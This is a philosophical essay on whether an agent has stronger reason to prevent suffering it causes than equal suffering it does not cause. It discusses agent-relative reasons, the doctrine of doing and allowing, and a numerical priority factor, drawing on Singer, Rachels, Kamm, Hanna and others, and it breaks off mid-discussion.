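# Whether preventing the suffering we cause takes priority over preventing equal suffering we did not cause

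## The question and the distinctions it rests on

Moral philosophers disagree about whether the cause of suffering affects how strong a reason people have to prevent it. Pain feels the same to the sufferer whatever caused it, which suggests that anyone who can help should prevent as much of it as possible. Yet most people also believe that we are responsible first for our own conduct, and that someone who has put another person in danger owes that person help before helping strangers. These beliefs conflict whenever a person, company or government can prevent either suffering that it causes or an equal amount that it does not cause, but not both.

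Anna and Ben, both strangers to you, are walking barefoot toward broken glass. Anna is about to step on a bottle you dropped by accident, and Ben on one the wind blew off a wall. Each will get the same cut and feel the same pain, and you have time to shout to only one of them. You seem to have stronger reason to warn Anna. The general claim behind this impression, the priority of own harms, is that an agent has stronger reason to prevent suffering it causes than equal suffering it does not cause.

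Philosophers have given three main answers. On the first, equal suffering matters equally, so you may as well toss a coin between Anna and Ben. On the second, each agent is responsible first for the harms it causes, because it stands in a special relation to what it does. On the third, you owe it to Anna to put her first because you endangered her. The dispute and most of its vocabulary come from an older dispute between consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, and deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome.

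### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

An agent-neutral reason is one that every agent shares in the same form, such as a reason to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. An agent-relative reason is one whose content refers to the agent who has it. According to *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (Hammerton 2017), Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, calling the two kinds "objective" and "subjective", and Derek Parfit introduced the present terms in 1979.

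Ridge (2017), in *Reasons for Action*, explains Nagel's version with a phone call. Suppose you have reason to call a friend because the call would make her happy. If all that counts is that somebody will be happier, you would have had just as much reason to call a stranger who would enjoy it equally, and your reason is agent-neutral. If it counts that she is *your* friend, the reason is agent-relative. Nagel's notation brings out the difference. With p standing for any person and A for any event, the two principles are:

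- p has reason to promote A if A would make somebody happy.
- p has reason to promote A if A would make a friend of p happy.

Only the principle about friendship has a p in its "if" clause. Principles about suffering can differ in the same way. "If A will prevent suffering, then p has reason to promote A" is agent-neutral, and "If A will prevent suffering that p causes, then p has reason to promote A" is agent-relative. Someone who believes in the priority of own harms will normally accept both, and so will think you have one reason to warn Ben and two to warn Anna. Hammerton counts a moral theory as agent-relative if it contains even one agent-relative rule, so a theory with a general duty to relieve suffering and a little extra weight for one's own harms counts as agent-relative.

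Everyone has the extra reason to prevent harms they themselves cause, so calling it agent-relative does not mean it is selfish. If a passer-by had dropped the bottle in Anna's path, the passer-by would have had the extra reason instead of you.

The distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral rules also differs from the distinction between flat prohibitions and rules about totals. In Hammerton's paired examples, "Do not kill innocent people" is agent-relative and "minimize the killing of innocent people" is agent-neutral. But a rule telling each agent to minimize *her own* killings is also agent-relative, although it concerns a total. The priority of own harms is closer to this last rule than to the prohibition, so it leaves open whether an agent should avoid causing harm at each moment or minimize the harm she causes over time. Hammerton discusses this question under the heading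 of moments. Suppose Sita has promised to do something for Chang today and comparable things for Ash and Bart tomorrow, and keeping her promise to Chang will make her unable to keep the other two. A rule against breaking a promise at each moment requires her to keep her promise to Chang, while a rule to break as few promises as possible over time requires her to break it. Someone who could prevent harm from two of her past acts only by committing a new harm faces the same choice with higher stakes.

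### Doing and allowing

The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm, other things equal. Unruh introduces it in *Letting Climate Change* with a standard pair of cases. In Push, you push a boulder, which rolls over someone and kills her. In Non-Diversion, a boulder is already rolling toward her, and you could stop it but don't, so she dies. If the doctrine is true, you need a stronger reason to justify your conduct in Push than in Non-Diversion.

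An example from Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* shows how much this can matter. A mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. If the driver stops to free Charlie, the two men will die, and it seems at least permissible to drive on. Now suppose that the boulder blocks the road, and the driver can get through in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. The choice is still between two lives and one, but pushing the boulder seems wrong.

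In her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) states the doctrine as the claim that agents have stronger moral reason against doing harm than against merely allowing it. Because this claim only compares reasons, doing harm can still be justified, and failing to help can still be wrong. The doctrine includes a constraint, which makes some harmful acts wrong even when they would reduce the total harm, and a prerogative, which permits people to leave some harm unprevented. For example, a couple may spend their money on a honeymoon even though a charity could have used it to relieve poverty.

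The distinction between doing and allowing harm is easily confused with others, several of which *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) separates from it. It differs from the distinction between intended and unintended harm, since a driver can kill without meaning to and an heir can deliberately let a child drown. It also doesn't depend on difficulty, since throwing a life preserver may take less effort than holding back from attacking someone who has treated you appallingly. Nor does it depend on certainty, since a poisoner whose small doses had a 20 per cent chance of failing has still killed when they work. On Philippa Foot's influential account, the distinction depends on the agent's relation to the sequence of events that ends in harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm, while someone who fails to halt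 it allows harm. Foot also counts enabling harm by removing a barrier to it as allowing harm, though others disagree.

None of this settles the case of the broken glass. You started the sequence that threatens Anna, but the bottle has left your hand, and all you can do now is shout or stay silent. Failing to warn Anna would be allowing harm, and so would failing to warn Ben. The doctrine only ranks doing harm against allowing it, so it does not rank these two failures against each other.

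The two cases still differ in that, if nobody stops them, you will have hurt Anna but not Ben. Unruh, following Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna, calls the first kind of case letting oneself do harm, which means failing to stop a harm that one's own earlier or later behaviour will otherwise cause. In Hanna's Poisoner, the stock example, someone has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the drinker. Unruh proposes classing the silence as an allowing and looking for a separate argument that one's own agency matters. The doctrine could instead cover such cases if the dropped bottle and the later silence counted as a single, extended doing. But if that made letting two people walk onto your glass morally equivalent to wounding two people now, you could justify wounding one bystander to reach them, which seems plainly impermissible.

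The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing and the priority of own harms are therefore independent. Someone could accept the doctrine and still think Anna and Ben have equal claims. It is also possible to reject the doctrine and favour Anna. For example, the kind of consequentialist Hammerton defends could do so, because they hold that the value of an outcome depends partly on whose acts it contains.

### Three stages of a harm

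Much of the confusion about priority comes from treating choices that arise at different times as the same choice. Unruh analyses letting oneself do harm as a sequence of harming behaviour, a possible intervention, and the outcome. An agent can therefore avoid starting a harm, stop a harm it has started, or repair one it has already done. These options compete with preventing unrelated suffering in different ways.

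**Not starting.** You are still holding the bottle, and you can reach Ben in time only by letting it fall where Anna will tread. Running would do harm to Anna, while staying would allow harm to Ben. This case has the same structure as the blocked mountain road, and the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing applies to it directly. Unruh describes a less dramatic case, in which a person prone to drunk driving ought to book a cab before going out, even if giving the fare to an effective charity would save a life. No harm is under way yet, and the choice is between spending the money on a precaution and spending it on helping someone else.

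In the **stopping** case, the bottle already lies broken on the path, and you can warn either Anna or Ben. Whichever one you warn, you prevent one harm and allow the other, so the only remaining difference is who or what set each harm going. This makes the case the cleanest test of whether preventing harms we caused takes priority.

A duty of repair is a duty to undo, reduce or compensate for a harm one has caused, and it can compete with preventing suffering. If you caused Anna to cut her foot, you can shorten her remaining pain by driving her to a doctor. If Ben also needs a lift, for an injury you did not cause, you are choosing between relieving her pain and relieving his equal pain. But once Anna's foot has healed, paying her compensation relieves no suffering, while the same money might spare somebody else a good deal. One can consistently hold that you should drive Anna first and deny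 that you should pay her before helping people who are in pain now.

Climate change involves something like all three. The responses Unruh lists include cutting emissions, using technology to reduce the carbon already in the atmosphere, and softening the effects of warming. Much of the damage comes decades after the emissions, so the same agent has many chances to intervene. On Unruh's account, if a government funds coal-fired power stations today and in fifty years passes up a chance to combat warming, it will have let itself do harm, even though different people will hold office by then.

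### What "equal" holds fixed

Calling the suffering *equal* means that the two cases differ only in whether you caused it. For Anna and Ben, the pain has the same intensity and duration, the number of sufferers is the same, the harm is equally likely if you do nothing, and preventing it has the same cost to you. Other features, such as friendship, a promise, or malice in causing the danger, can also strengthen a duty to help. Unruh varies several of these and finds that the pull toward helping one's own victim remains when the victim is a stranger, when the agent meant no harm, and when someone pressured the agent into the act.

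This way of arguing from matched pairs has a known weakness. James Rachels used it to argue against the moral importance of the distinction between doing and allowing. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with another who comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan, whose reply Woollard and colleagues set out, objected that this inference works only on the substantial assumption that a factor that matters anywhere makes a difference in every matched pair. By the same objection, indifference between Anna and Ben would not prove that causing suffering never counts, and a firm preference for Anna would not prove that it counts to the same degree elsewhere.

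Real choices rarely involve two harms that differ only in who causes them. The harm we cause is often easier to prevent, since we may only need to stop doing something, while helping a stranger takes time and money. We may also know more about it. A wholly agent-neutral morality would endorse a person's attending first to the harms she causes for these reasons, so her behaviour is no evidence that she gives them any priority because she caused them.

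The differences may support the opposite conclusion for harm to future generations. Unruh's thesis lists several features that make such harm hard to compare with harm to people alive now. The harm may not occur, and agents can often intervene again before it does. Our acts also have indirect effects that no one can predict. Large policies, such as those behind climate change, may even change which people come to exist, making it unclear whether anyone is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

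### The priority factor

Anyone who accepts some priority for own harms has to say how much. Unruh puts this challenge to those who favour their own victims: they need to explain "why it should count for as much as our intuitions seem to suggest", and not merely why it counts. A single number makes the question definite. Let H be the amount of suffering of your own making that you could prevent, and E the amount of unrelated suffering that you could prevent elsewhere instead. The priority factor, k, is the number of units of unrelated suffering that would balance one unit of suffering you cause. You should prevent your own harm first when

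k × H > E

and turn to the other suffering when E is larger than k × H. Four positions are worth telling apart.

- No priority: k = 1. The larger amount wins, and when the amounts are equal you may choose either.
- A tie-breaker: the larger amount still wins, but in an exact tie your own harm comes first.
- A finite weight: k is greater than 1, so your own harm can come first even when it is the smaller, though enough suffering elsewhere will outweigh it.
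- Absolute priority: no amount of suffering elsewhere is enough. In effect k is infinite.

Suppose we can score pain from 0 to 10 and multiply the score by hours and by the number of people, although some philosophers reject adding up different people's pains in this way. Anna's cut would hurt at level 6 for five hours, which makes 30 units, and Ben's would be the same. Consider three cases, in which Ben is alone, with two friends, or with forty-nine friends, all about to tread on the windblown glass and all close enough to hear one shout. The windblown glass would then cause 30, 90 or 1,500 units of suffering. If the finite weight k is 4, Anna's 30 units count as 120.

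| Position | Ben alone (30) | Ben and two friends (90) | Ben and forty-nine friends (1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | either | Ben's group | Ben's group |
| Tie-breaker | Anna | Ben's group | Ben's group |
| Finite weight, k = 4 | Anna | Anna | Ben's group |
| Absolute priority | Anna | Anna | Anna |

With three people on Ben's side, the balance point is k = 3, since 3 × 30 = 90. The balance point also depends on probability. If Anna has an even chance of missing the glass, her expected suffering falls to 15 units. A k of 4 raises that only to 60, which is less than 90, so you should now shout to the three. Two people who agree about k can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about the odds.

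The factor k may differ from stage to stage. If it is wrong for the driver to push the boulder onto Charlie to save two others, then two deaths do not outweigh one that the driver would cause, so k is at least 2 for not starting a harm. It is probably lower for stopping a harm already under way. Unruh concludes that the reason to prevent harm from one's own past or future acts is weaker than the reason against doing harm, but stronger than the reason to prevent harm unrelated to oneself. On this view, k for stopping a harm is above 1 but below its value for not starting one.

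A constant k may also be too simple. Kagan's objection to Rachels applies to multipliers too, because a weight of 4 for a cut foot might be wrong for a death, or for a thousand cut feet. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), some deontologists regard constraints against harming as absolute, while others allow exceptions, especially where nothing else would avert a catastrophe. A constraint with exceptions only for catastrophes is hard to express with one finite multiplier, because a k high enough to rule out causing grave harm for any ordinary gain may be far too high for a cut foot.

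## The view that equal suffering has an equal claim, whoever caused it

The simplest answer to the case of the broken glass is that you have equally strong reason to prevent either cut, because both would hurt equally. Impartialists give this answer, and so set the priority factor k at 1. If even one friend of Ben's would also be cut, they would have you protect Ben and his friend rather than Anna, even though Anna would be cut by your bottle.

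### Singer's principle and the badness of pain

Much of this view's appeal comes from a principle about aid that Peter Singer proposed in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He was writing about the refugees of East Bengal, at least nine million people whom poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left destitute. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also gives a milder version, which he thinks is enough for famine relief, that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should therefore wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. Singer points out that neither version makes any allowance for the victim's distance or for the number of other people who could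 help.

Neither version of Singer's principle mentions how the victim came to be in danger. Singer doesn't discuss this, though he notes that such emergencies have both natural and man-made causes, and he treats them all alike. But the principle doesn't establish the impartialist view that equal suffering has an equal claim, whoever caused it. Suppose two children are drowning, you knocked one of them in, and you can reach only one. The principle forbids you to walk on, but it leaves open which child to save, because saving either means losing the other, a loss of comparable importance. Singer also counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a sacrifice. Someone who believes it is wrong in itself to abandon a child you knocked in can therefore accept the whole principle and still choose to save that child.

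Impartialists therefore need the further premise that pain gives other people a reason to act because of what it is like for the person who has it. What pain is like does not depend on who caused it, so if the reason to prevent it comes wholly from its badness, equal pains give equal reasons. The word "wholly" is open to doubt, because those who favour Anna can agree that her pain is no worse than Ben's and still say that you have a second reason to prevent it, namely that you would be its cause. Impartialists have to show that this second reason does not exist, which is hard to prove.

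In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), Rachels argues that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, a claim he calls the Equivalence Thesis. He starts from the formal principle that if the same reasons count for and against two acts, neither is preferable. Killing, he argues, is bad mainly because the victim loses his life, and secondarily because other people grieve or lose his support. The same reasons apply equally to letting someone die when you could have saved him. Rachels admits that he has only inductive support for the claim that the reasons are the same, since somebody may always find a relevant difference that he missed.

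Rachels examines three proposed differences between killing and letting die. The philosopher Richard Trammell had observed that we can completely discharge a duty not to kill, but never a duty to save everyone in need. Rachels replies that this only limits the people we must save to those we can save, and leaves the duty to each of them as strong as before. Another suggestion is that we do nothing when we let someone die. Rachels answers that letting the person die is itself something we do, just as we can insult a man by not shaking his hand. Trammell also pointed out that a person we fail to save may find another rescuer. Rachels answers that in that case the person survives, so we have not let anyone die. Anna and Ben differ in where the bottle came from, not in any of these three ways, and Rachels's argument does not address that difference.

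McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, finds it hard to believe that how an agent helps bring about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. If you let two people die rather than kill one, an extra life is lost, with all the good it would have contained, and he doubts that the manner of acting on a single occasion could outweigh that. The same doubt applies to the priority factor, since setting k at 3 implies that you should save the one person you endangered and let two strangers die. It does not apply to a mere tie-breaker, because a tie-breaker never leads to more deaths.

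Critics often object that impartialism is too demanding. Trammell said that denying the distinction would daunt even "a philosophical John the Baptist", since anyone who ought to give up a five-dollar record to feed a starving person ought to give up the next record too. Frances Kamm, who defends the distinction case by case, doubts that impartialists believe their own theory. In Voorhoeve's interview *Frances Kamm* (2009), she says that they plead weakness when they don't give $1,000 to save a life, but that nobody would offer that excuse for killing a stranger to keep $1,000. Rachels accepts the demands as part of his view. But these complaints concern how much we must do for others in total, while the priority of own harms concerns what we should do first. A person who will give only one hour a month to preventing suffering can still use that hour impartially.

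### The bathtub cases and the replies

The best-known argument that causing a harm is in itself no worse than allowing it is the bathtub comparison in Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith and Jones each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already drowning and leaves him there, ready to push his head back under if necessary. If letting die were in itself less bad than killing, Jones would have a partial defense in saying that he only stood there, and Rachels finds that defense grotesque. He thinks killing seems worse because most killings we hear of are murders for gain, while most cases of letting die involve doctors with humane motives. An impartialist can argue similarly that when harms we cause seem worse, we may be responding to the carelessness that often accompanies them.

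*The additive fallacy* (Kagan 1988) deepens Kagan's objection to arguing from matched pairs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks Rachels must assume that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Kagan asks why the factors should add up when they might, for example, multiply. Doubling a reason of zero strength makes no difference, but doubling a strong one makes a great difference. He also notes that other matched pairs point the other way. In one of Trammell's, for example, it seems worse to shoot a stranger because a thief will otherwise take your $1,000 than to refuse $1,000 that would save a stranger's life. If one pair proves that killing is no worse than letting die, the other proves that it is worse, so the inference can't be valid in both. Rachels distrusts his own reaction to Trammell's pair because either way the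 stranger is dead and you have your money. That response assumes that only results matter, which his opponents deny.

Scott Hill objected in 2018 that the two men do not face the same options, since Jones could kill the boy or let him die, while Smith could not merely let him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than either Smith or Jones.

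Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the distinction as one between rights. On his account, the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep your neighbours out, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them cannot show which would have needed more. The same problem arises for priority, because a case with nobody in Ben's position cannot show whether Ben's need justifies leaving Anna to be cut.

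Kamm, in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, comes closest to the present question. Her Post-Efforts Test supposes that the child in the bath is still alive, and asks how great a loss we could impose on the culprit to save her. Kamm thinks the person who pushed the child under must bear a loss as great as the one she threatened to inflict. If nothing else would work, we could even shoot her so that her fall into the water forced the child out. We could not do that to a person who merely watched, or even shoot off one of her arms to make her reach out with the other. The attacker's remorse does not reduce the loss she must bear. Kamm also suggests that we might demand more of a driver who ran over one person while rushing five to hospital than of the malicious onlooker, though the onlooker horrifies us more, so the greater demand may not depend on malice.

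Both culprits now have the same task, getting a child out of the water, and differ only in how the child came to be there. That makes the test much more relevant to Anna and Ben than the original bathtub cases were. But it weighs the child's interests against the culprit's, not against a second child's. An impartialist can agree that whoever created the need for rescue should bear the burden of it, without agreeing that the child she pushed has a stronger claim than another child drowning nearby. A direct test would involve someone who could save only one of two children, just one of whom she had pushed. Kamm's judgments do give the priority some indirect support. If you would be obliged to give up an arm for the child you pushed but only your dry clothes for the other, it would be odd, though not contradictory, for the two to have equal claims on you when saving either required the same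 sacrifice.

Her strongest example against equal claims is a runaway trolley heading for five people, with a lever that would send it toward five others. Everyone stands to lose the same, so a strict impartialist should be indifferent, yet it seems clear that a bystander must not pull the lever. Because this example is about starting a harm, an impartialist could concede it, accept a constraint on doing harm, and still maintain that people already in danger have equal claims to rescue, whoever endangered them. That weaker position is enough to justify tossing a coin between Anna and Ben.

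### What the victim has reason to care about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sceptical about the constraint, at least when its defenders treat the difference between doing and allowing as important in its own right. In his version of a case discussed by Kamm, Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she is late. On one road, Wilfred lies injured on the verge and will die unless she stops. On another, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get past only by running him over. Many people think that she may drive on in the first case but must accept her own death in the second. Suppose she sees him from a distance and cannot tell which road she is on. Her life depends on the answer, so the difference must be very important, and Carlsmith asks who it is important to.

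Whether a bystander starts an avalanche or fails to stop it doesn't seem important to Wilfred, who loses everything either way. If an avalanche is going to kill him, he has no reason to pay to have it be the kind a bystander failed to stop. A friend who spent money arranging this would do better to give it to Wilfred's children. It is also hard to see how dying would serve any interest of Maria's, and Persson finds something self-indulgent in special concern for one's own violations. One could say that Wilfred has a stronger claim against being killed, whether or not anyone has reason to care about the difference. Carlsmith thinks this makes morality alien to the people who are supposed to live by it, but he concedes that a theory of such basic claims may fit our considered judgments better than any other.

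The objection also applies to the broken glass. Anna has no reason to hope that the wind blew the bottle into her path. If anything, she should hope the bottle is yours, since many people in your position would then warn her first.

One reply is that Anna may have a claim against you that Ben does not, even though her injury would be no worse than his. Suppose you borrowed £50 from Carla, and the wind blew £50 of Dev's into a river. Both are short by the same amount, but only Carla has a claim to your £50, so a special claim need not rest on a greater loss. Carla's claim is worth having because everyone has reason to want lending to be safe. Carlsmith accepts special duties to family and friends on similar grounds, because people have reason to care about those relationships. A defender of Anna's claim needs a comparable explanation. Saying that she has reason to care about not being wronged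 assumes that you would wrong her by warning Ben, which is the point in dispute.

One candidate comes from Kamm, who argues that what a person has independently of you has a special protection against you. Anna would have walked home unhurt if you had never come along, but Ben would have been cut. This is a plain fact about the two of them, so appealing to it is not circular. It is still an open question whether Anna has any reason to care about this fact beyond what it might entitle her to.

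Kamm and Quinn also say what potential victims gain from a constraint on doing harm. Quinn says they gain authority over their own bodies. If others were allowed to injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you lost, your body would in effect belong to the community. Kamm tells Voorhoeve that if it were permissible to kill one person to stop five murders, everybody, including the five, would have the lower status of beings whom others can use. Kagan has objected that a rule against such killing also lowers people's status, because it makes them less "saveable". Even if Kamm and Quinn are right, they have answered Carlsmith only in the case of Wilfred on the bridge. If you shout to Ben, you do nothing further to Anna and you do not use her. In the same interview Kamm says that when we can protect either one person or five from having their rights violated, without mistreating anybody,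 we should protect the five. She does not say whether it would matter if one of the violations were our own.

### Equal claims without consequentialism

People can deny the priority without being consequentialists, though Singer and Rachels can give the opposite impression. They can instead hold that equal suffering gives people an equal right to help. In *Many Roads Lead to Prioritizing Suffering Reduction*, the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, counts a right to be spared severe suffering among the strongest candidates for a positive right, meaning a right to be helped. If everyone holds this right against anyone able to help, it protects the victim of a landslide as fully as the victim of an assault, because it is a right to be spared the suffering itself. Someone who believes in this right can also believe that torturing one person to spare two is wrong, which a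 consequentialist who counts only suffering must deny. If she can help only one of two people in equal agony, she will toss a coin, because each has a right to her help.

Other theories lead to similar duties of aid. The Center cites Kant's argument that nobody could rationally will a world in which people ignored those in distress, because they would then have no help themselves. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which we may act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, might also support a coin toss. Ben could object to a rule that you must help your own victim first, citing as much pain as Anna could cite against the opposite rule. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding describe both causing severe suffering and failing to prevent it as generally grave moral failures. Their reasons for treating such suffering as urgent, including how it feels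 and the sufferer's lack of consent, apply to Ben as much as to Anna.

None of these arguments rules out the priority. These writers mostly want to show that suffering matters more than other things, and one can agree while giving extra weight to the suffering one causes. The Center mentions W. D. Ross's separate duties of not harming and of helping, and a follower of Ross could easily treat the duty not to harm as stronger. Anna might also hold two rights, one against everybody to be spared severe suffering and another against you in particular. One could object that the second right adds nothing because the first is already as strong as a right can be, but one of Kamm's cases counts against this. We know that John maliciously let Mary die, and then discover that he had also caused her plight. Kamm thinks we could now demand more of him to undo the harm, which would make no sense if the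 demand had already been at its maximum.

A right to be spared *severe* suffering also has a threshold, and a cut foot probably falls below it. Someone could therefore give severe suffering, such as burns or starvation, equal weight whoever caused it, and still put her own victims first when the harm is minor. Her k would be above 1 for minor harms and equal to 1 for severe suffering.

### Why impartialists may still attend to their own harms first

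If impartialists tell you to address the harms you caused before other harms, it is because they take your having caused a harm as evidence that your help will do the most good there. Whether that evidence is reliable is an empirical question.

One reason to prioritize the harms you cause is that you usually know more about them. Singer considers a parallel argument for helping people nearby, whose needs we may be better able to judge. He thinks it may once have justified helping the poor of one's own town before famine victims in India, until fast communications and expert observers in famine areas removed the advantage. To rely on the argument from knowledge, we need evidence that the person who causes a harm understands it, and how to stop it, better than she understands the alternatives. A factory manager may be the only person who knows what is in the drains until an inspector publishes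 the readings. Someone whose emissions will hurt people on another continent decades from now may know far less about those people than about the patients in her local hospital.

Stopping the harm we cause is also often easy. Jonathan Bennett, whose account of doing and allowing is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this largely explains why killing seems worse than letting die. In his view, you make a harm happen when most of the other things you could have done would have avoided it, so such harms tend to be easy to avoid. Where two harms are equally hard to avoid, he sees no moral difference. We need to know the cost of sparing each person, which rises as the cheaper measures are used up. Imagine a dye works that makes its neighbours ill. A first filter costs £10,000 and spares 100 people a week of stomach cramps each, at £100 per person. A second costs £200,000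 and spares five more, at £40,000 each. A clinic elsewhere can spare people the same week of cramps, from an infection unconnected with the dye works, for £500 each. An impartialist would fit the first filter and then fund the clinic. Putting the second filter before the clinic requires a k above 80, because the filter costs 80 times as much per person.

The deterrence argument is that people take more care if they expect to have to deal with their own damage first. This works only if they know the rule, can foresee the harm, think others will trace it to them, and change their behaviour. It gives no reason to put your own victim first when the accident was unforeseeable, or when nobody will learn that the bottle was yours. Even where the rule would deter people, a penalty might work just as well. You could warn Ben and his friends, let Anna be cut, and pay a fine large enough to make others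 more careful with their bottles.

Finally, if everyone looks after the harms they cause, people duplicate less work. Voorhoeve suggests to Kamm that some of our intuitions may come from such a moral division of labour, and may be untrustworthy in imaginary cases where the reasons for it are absent. Kamm replies that she can vividly imagine such a case, with all the facts known, and still see the difference. The practical argument needs evidence that most serious harms have somebody able and willing to deal with them. Rachels imagines two well-off friends who come across two starving children. One friend will do nothing. The other feeds one child and watches the second die, explaining that she was his friend's responsibility. Other harms have no responsible person at all. If people dealt only with glass they had broken themselves, nobody would warn Ben, and much of the wild animal suffering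 that the philosopher Jeff Sebo discusses has no human cause.

All these reasons support a general rule better than they support following it in every case. Singer makes a similar point about how much a moral code should demand. Some philosophers argue that people will stop complying altogether if a code demands too much. Singer treats this as a difficult empirical question, and adds that it bears on what we should require of others, not on what we ourselves ought to do. Similarly, an impartialist might teach her children to clean up their own messes first, but break the rule herself when she could clearly prevent more suffering elsewhere.

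In the case of Anna and Ben, we stipulated that you know equally much about both and that shouting a warning to either takes the same effort. If we add that nobody will find out whose bottle it was and that no one else is near, the practical reasons for warning Anna rather than Ben no longer apply. An impartialist who still feels drawn to warn Anna has to treat the feeling as a habit that is useful in ordinary life but misleading here.

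## The view that each agent answers first for its own harms

The standard case against giving the two kinds of suffering equal priority comes from Hanna (2015), in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past*. A woman has put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. She can still warn him, but two strangers are drowning in a shallow pond, and she doesn't have time to save them as well. An impartialist would have her save the strangers, because two deaths are worse than one. Hanna thinks that, intuitively, the woman must warn the man, and Unruh agrees. If they are right, the priority factor k for stopping a harm is greater than 2, since preventing one death she would cause outweighs preventing two she would not.

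Most of us probably picture a murderer here, which may distort our reaction, so Unruh changes the story. In one version, the woman put the poison in the teapot because she could find no other safe place to hide it from a Mad Poisoner who was about to visit. In another, she thought she was adding sugar, because one of the people who will drink the tea had mislabeled a jar of arsenic. Unruh still thinks she should deal with the teapot first in both cases. Some readers will feel less drawn to put the man who mislabeled the jar first, because he had at least as much to do with his danger as she did.

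One explanation of Hanna's verdict is that the woman is responsible first for what she does and only then for anything else that happens, so she must deal with her own poison before the pond. Hanna doubts that this can be defended, and argues that the most promising answers available to deontologists all run into difficulties.

### Letting oneself do harm

Suppose the poisoner stays silent and the man drinks. The poison she put there hours ago kills him, not her silence. But her silence determines, after the fact, that what she did this morning was a killing. If she had warned him, it would have been a failed attempt.

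Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, argues that an attacker who could still save her victim is not still in the middle of killing him. In a case called the Inconclusive Agent, a sadist has stabbed someone, who will bleed to death in about half an hour, and now sits beside the victim wondering whether to give first aid. Suppose a bystander who had nothing to do with the stabbing has the same thoughts and also does nothing. Steuwer finds it artificial to say that one of them is at that moment doing harm while the other allows it. The stabbing is over, even if we can't yet tell whether it was a killing. Similarly, a footballer has finished his shot before we know whether he has scored, because that depends on what the goalkeeper does next. The stabbing is unusual only in that the attacker is also the person who can still prevent the result.

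Unruh, who also classes the silence as allowing harm, considers putting such cases in a third category between doing and allowing, called "dallowing". She decides against it because calling the silence "dallowing" implies that it is harder to justify than ordinary allowing and easier to justify than doing, but doesn't explain by how much or why. Her own classification still needs an explanation of why the agent's role in the case makes this allowing more serious than others.

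Ingmar Persson, who thinks there is no good reason for the extra weight, named it the self-other divide. It separates harms that come from the agent's own agency from all other harms, so other people's crimes are grouped with landslides. (He distinguishes it from a "present-self focus", which gives extra weight to what the agent does now.) One of Steuwer's cases suggests that this grouping is right. Two trolleys are heading for workmen on two tracks, and you can divert only one. A villain set one going, and the other broke loose by itself. If it were worse to allow a killing than a fatal accident, you would have to stop the villain's trolley, yet it seems all right to toss a coin. So the reason to warn the tea drinker can't be that killings in general are more important to prevent than accidents, and must have something to do with whose killing this would be.

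### Taking responsibility for what one does

In 2004 Samuel Scheffler argued that people cannot hold themselves to any moral requirement without giving their own conduct special importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his argument into two parts. Someone who holds herself to a requirement, whatever its content, sees herself as having reasons to act in one way rather than another, and takes on the task of keeping her conduct in line with them. This is something she does, not something she allows to happen, so she has already accepted a special responsibility for what she does.

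In the second part, Scheffler argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this. If a rule told everyone to make the best possible use of every opportunity to improve outcomes, people who followed it would have to regard their own actions, and everyone else's, purely as means to that end. But people who hold one another to a rule also blame those who break it, and whether someone deserves blame does not depend on whether blaming her would do any good. Scheffler concludes that a morality consisting of such a rule is unstable, because nobody can hold people to it while viewing their actions in the purely instrumental way it requires.

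If Scheffler's argument succeeds, the poisoner has a special responsibility for what she does this afternoon, whether she gives a warning or wades into a pond. That gives her a reason to choose well, but not to let this morning's act affect her choice. The second part of the argument does not help her either. It yields some distinction between doing and allowing harm, but whichever rescue she attempts, she allows the other harm. The argument therefore supports a ban on harming but, as it stands, no priority in aiding. To get the priority, we would have to add that controlling one's conduct includes controlling what it leads to, for as long as one still can. This is not far-fetched, since we would think poorly of an archer who aimed with great care and then lost interest in where the arrow was going. But an impartialist will reply that the archer should look out for everybody in danger, whether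 from her arrow or from anything else.

An argument from trust has a similar limit. Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Civic Trust*, begins from our need to ride a bus or stand in line with strangers without being afraid of them. We can reasonably do so only if they refuse to harm us in certain ways, even when harming us would serve their purposes. Someone who steals whenever he is unlikely to get caught does not deserve this trust. Police officers who would chase a violent criminal at some risk to bystanders may still deserve it, if the risk is proportionate to the good they expect to do.

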